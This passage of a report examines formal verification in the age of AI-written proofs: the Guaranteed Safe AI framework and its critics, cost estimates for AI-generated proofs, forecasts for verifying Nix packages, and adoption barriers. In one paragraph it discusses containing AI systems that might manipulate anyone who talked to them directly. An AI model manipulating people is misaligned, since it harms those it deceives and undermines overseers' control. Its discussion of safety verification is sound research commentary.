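3 × max(0, a) − 2 × max(0, b) > 0,

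where a and b are measurements from an image. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the left side is at least 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. This proves that small changes around a = 1 and b = 0.5 never alter the answer. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, and a network that reports a pedestrian in every image would pass the same test. Larger networks are harder to analyse. Each "max" can be on or off, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Calculating with ranges avoids listing these combinations, but the ranges may become too wide to prove anything useful.

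Some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe in the world. In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed that powerful AI should run only on software and hardware with machine-checkable proofs of safety. They suggested using AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people could verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, sets out a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

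Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to models and not to the world, and that the most worrying threats involve biological and social systems too complex to model well. He also criticised advocates for expecting proofs to guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the framework, because a safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm instead of requiring it to be zero.

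This reply answers the complaint about 0% but not the one about models. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε whenever the model is adequate, and the model is inadequate with probability δ, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is about 1%. A better proof would barely lower the total, because it can reduce only ε. Reducing δ requires better knowledge of the world.

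Another reply to Dickson cited Gödel's completeness theorem as showing that any safety property that holds has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow logically from the chosen axioms. Someone must still find axioms that describe the world correctly, which is the step Dickson doubts.

A world model can be inexact as long as it allows everything that can really happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and it may also allow things that cannot happen. For example, suppose a car's brakes slow it by between 4 and 9 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the car stops within 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres, whatever the exact deceleration.

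It is less clear whether anyone can build a useful model of this kind for human behavior. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 framework, defends the framework partly as a way to use AI systems that might be able to manipulate anyone who talked to them directly. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model in which people might do anything would be sound, but it would rule out almost no harm. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only for tasks whose results they could formally verify.

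Another participant in the discussion thought most of the proposals were immature but the plan to improve software security was worth saving. The proofs for Signal and the open-source libraries have since strengthened the case for that plan. The world model for these proofs had to describe only a computer, and the designers of its processor publish what each instruction does.

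## Costs, forecasts and what experts expect

The hand-written proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Assuming a round $200,000 per year for an expert, the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C. When an AI writes the proof, much of the cost is for tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

### What an AI-written proof costs

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Rereading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens. This discount matters for proofs because an agent rereads the same files after every rejected attempt. Rereading 100,000 stored tokens a thousand times costs $20, compared with $400 at the full price.

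A very large mathematical proof gives a rough idea of the total cost. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $120,000 at Opus 5.5's price, or just under a cent per line. At that rate, the average no-crash proof from the 123 open-source libraries, which is 750,000 lines long, would cost about $7,000, and all 180 million lines would cost about $1.7 million.

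These estimates are rough, and the true figures could be several times higher or lower. Proofs about machine code are very repetitive, so a script may write some of the lines. But the estimates leave out the tokens the model reads, and Claude wrote far more Rocq during the library project than ended up in the finished proofs.

Human labour is the other cost, and estimates of how much AI saves vary widely. Lean reports that verifying the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, took 27 working days with Claude. (A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data.) Doing it by hand would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long. Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold saving for translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq to Lean, which took about two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years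 by hand.

The textbook was a favourable case because, according to Theorem's *lf-lean*, the original already defined what "correct" meant for each statement. The 350-fold figure counts only people's time, not computing. In both projects, the time for manual work is an estimate, because nobody repeated the job by hand.

Estimates like these can be badly wrong. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Galois' 2025 account of formalising an old research paper in Lean, mentions a trial in which programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The Lean project itself probably took longer with Claude than it would have by hand. Claude was usually right after some guidance, but it occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them. Undoing this took hours of an expert's attention. The subscription cost at most about $100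 a month, so the expert's time was nearly the whole expense.

### How fast the cost is falling

Proofs become cheaper when token prices fall or when models need fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that typical work costs 40% less than with Opus 5, the previous version. Token prices fell by 20%. If every price had fallen by that much, the model would also have to use about 25% fewer tokens to reach the 40% saving, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But the price of rereading stored text fell by 60%, so the actual reduction in tokens may be smaller.

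The October report on the 123 libraries also compares two models on 36 small verification tasks. On half of them, the newer model used about 40% fewer tokens. Anthropic and its partner Theorem estimate that the speed of verification is doubling about every two months. At that pace, a 40% reduction would take about six weeks. But small tasks are weak evidence about proofs of 750,000 lines, and the 40% figure covers only half of the tasks.

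A doubling every two months is very fast even for AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Theorem argued in February that verification was catching up with ordinary programming, which would make a faster trend plausible for a while. It is less clear why it should continue once verification has caught up.

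### The Nix projection

Anthropic and Theorem apply their trend to Nix, a system for building and installing software that comes with a very large collection of open-source packages. These packages share a lot of code, so one proof can serve many of them. Verifying OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, would cost about $220,000. Nearly 16,000 other packages depend on it, so the cost comes to

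$220,000 / 16,000 ≈ $14 per package.

The projected cost of covering 95% of the collection's machine code by the end of 2027 is about $134 million. For this to come true, several conditions have to hold:

- Verification must keep getting faster at the same rate for 14 months. Seven doublings make it 128 times as fast.
- Faster verification must be cheaper in proportion. If a model works twice as fast but costs twice as much per hour, nothing is saved.
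- A proof about a shared library must be reusable in proofs about the programs that call it. This requires a complete contract for the library.
- The remaining packages must resemble the ones Claude has already verified. Those were single-threaded and static, while most Nix packages use dynamic linking.

The first condition has a large effect on the price. The table below shows how the price rises if progress is slower, assuming that $134 million is right for a two-month doubling time. The last two columns differ in when the work takes place. Waiting until the end of 2027 takes full advantage of falling prices, so slower progress raises the price more in that case.

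| Doubling time | Speed-up by end of 2027 | Cost if all the work waits until then | Cost if the work is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 times | $134 million | $134 million |
| 3.6 months | 15 times | $1.2 billion | $227 million |
| 4 months | 11 times | $1.5 billion | $246 million |

With a doubling time of four months, the 128-fold speed-up would arrive in early 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Even $1.5 billion is not an impossible sum to spend on software that much of the world uses. A much slower trend would therefore change the projected date and price, but not the general conclusion that verifying a large share of open-source software is becoming affordable.

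Theorem also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because it sells verification. Huge Magazine (2026) describes it as a four-person start-up that is training models to make verification 10,000 times faster. Its founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, helped write the October report. A 10,000-fold speed-up takes just over 13 doublings, or about 27 months at the report's estimated rate.

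### Costs that remain when proofs are cheap

If a project spent $400,000 on proofs and $100,000 on writing and reviewing the specification, making proofs 128 times cheaper would cut the total from $500,000 to about $103,000. Further progress on proofs could then save at most about $3,000. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, say that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

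Five people worked on the Signal project for four weeks, including the time they spent directing the agents. At $200,000 a year each, their labor would cost about $77,000. Most software lacks the exact definitions that this team could start from, and even specialists make mistakes when writing specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis for funders of which software to verify first, cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

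Definitions need review too. Galois says definitions made up more than 60% of the Lean code in its 2025 project, but by its own line counts, 1,232 of the 2,535 lines were proof, so everything else came to just over half. Chaudhuri's team did far better, with 250 lines of proof for every line people had to trust. The human effort a proof requires depends much more on this ratio than on the proof's length.

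Checking takes little computing time by comparison. At an assumed speed of a thousand lines a second, one processor would check 180 million lines in 50 hours, and many processors can share the work. But anyone who doesn't want to take the result on trust has to repeat the check.

Changes to the software are a bigger expense. Suppose OpenSSL's developers release ten new versions a year, and repairing the proof costs 5% of the original price each time. The repairs then cost $110,000 a year, half as much as the first proof. The problem is worse for proofs about machine code, because a new compiler can invalidate them. In Nix, a change to the compiler or a shared library triggers a rebuild of everything that depends on it. The price of verifying the whole collection once therefore covers only the versions in it at that time. AI should make the repairs cheaper as well, but there is little evidence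 yet of how much.

### Getting people to use verified code

Programmers may not adopt verified software even if it is free. One example in the analysis for funders is miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but most programmers still use OpenSSL. Programs call the two libraries in different ways, so switching means rewriting every program that uses OpenSSL. Firefox did adopt code from HACL\*, a verified cryptography library, but the generated code's style was an obstacle because it did not match the rest of the browser's code. Operators of power or water systems may hesitate to install even urgent security patches, let alone a new library.

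Verifying the code that people already run avoids most of these problems. Signal's users benefit from the proofs about libsignal without having to switch to anything. But when a proof exposes a bug, someone still has to accept the fix. *Patching All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that human maintainers could become overloaded, particularly if attackers disguise malicious changes as helpful patches. A proof that the patched program meets its specification would help, but a maintainer who distrusts AI-written code would have to trust the specification instead.

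The post also discusses who would pay. Verifying OpenSSL costs only $14 per dependent package if all 16,000 contribute. If only 1% do, each has to pay about $1,400, and the other 99% get the same benefit free. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but don't solve it, because the developers of each package still gain by waiting for someone else to pay. This is a reason for governments, foundations or large companies to fund the work.

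### Which programs to verify first

The analysis for funders answers this with the square law for proof effort. If seL4's 10,000 lines took 20 person-years, then with a budget of B person-years and an AI that makes the work s times faster, the largest program that people could verify has

10,000 × √(B × s / 20) lines.

The analysis sets B at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort that went into writing Linux. Without AI, the formula gives about 194,000 lines. A tenfold speed-up raises this to about 610,000 and a hundredfold one to 1.9 million, because program size grows with the square root of the speed-up. The analysis rounds these figures down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million.

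The analysis puts the most plausible speed-up over the next few years at three to ten times. It therefore recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as the database SQLite (156,000), the file-transfer library libcurl (149,000) and zlib (55,000), and verifying only the design of larger systems. It also recommends planning for adoption before the work starts.

Its forecast of the effort required already looks too high. Even with a tenfold speed-up, the formula gives 60 person-years for zlib, whereas Claude's proof for the Linux kernel's version of zlib was only one part of a project that took a few weeks. The kernel's version is smaller than the full library, but not by enough to explain the difference. The list of programs is still sensible because it favours small, stable code with many users, and those are advantages however much effort a proof takes.

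A trial funded by RAND, a research organisation, should provide better data. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the company's plan, with Math, Inc., to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that carry out the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. The two companies want to prove that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol. The square law predicts that verifying a program of this length would take about 0.29 person-years, or 15 weeks of one expert's time. The trial is especially useful because its organisers announced the target before they knew whether they would succeed, unlike reports that cover only finished proofs.

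### What experts expect

The largest survey of specialists predates AI systems that can write long proofs. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) collected answers from 130 prominent people in the field, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Respondents saw engineers' lack of training as a leading obstacle to wider use in industry. AI removes part of this obstacle because engineers no longer need to know how to write proofs, but they still need training to read formal specifications.

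Such a survey is good evidence of what practitioners had found difficult, but much weaker evidence of how much software people will eventually verify. The organisers chose people who had made their careers in formal methods and so were likely to think well of them. Programmers who had tried formal methods and given up, or managers who had decided against paying for them, might have given different answers.

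More recent opinions come mostly from individuals, many of whom work for companies that sell verification or AI. Some of their predictions have come true. In 2025, when Claude still needed constant supervision, Galois expected that AI might soon prove theorems as well as human experts. Within about a year, Claude had proved every lemma in the core of Iris. Keles, a software testing researcher, wrote in December 2025 that AI was making formal verification mainstream, and in November 2026 he considered this hard to dispute. He points to the growing number of start-ups and to interest from the leaders of major AI coding products. These are signs of attention and investment, but weak evidence of how much of the software in daily use has a proof.
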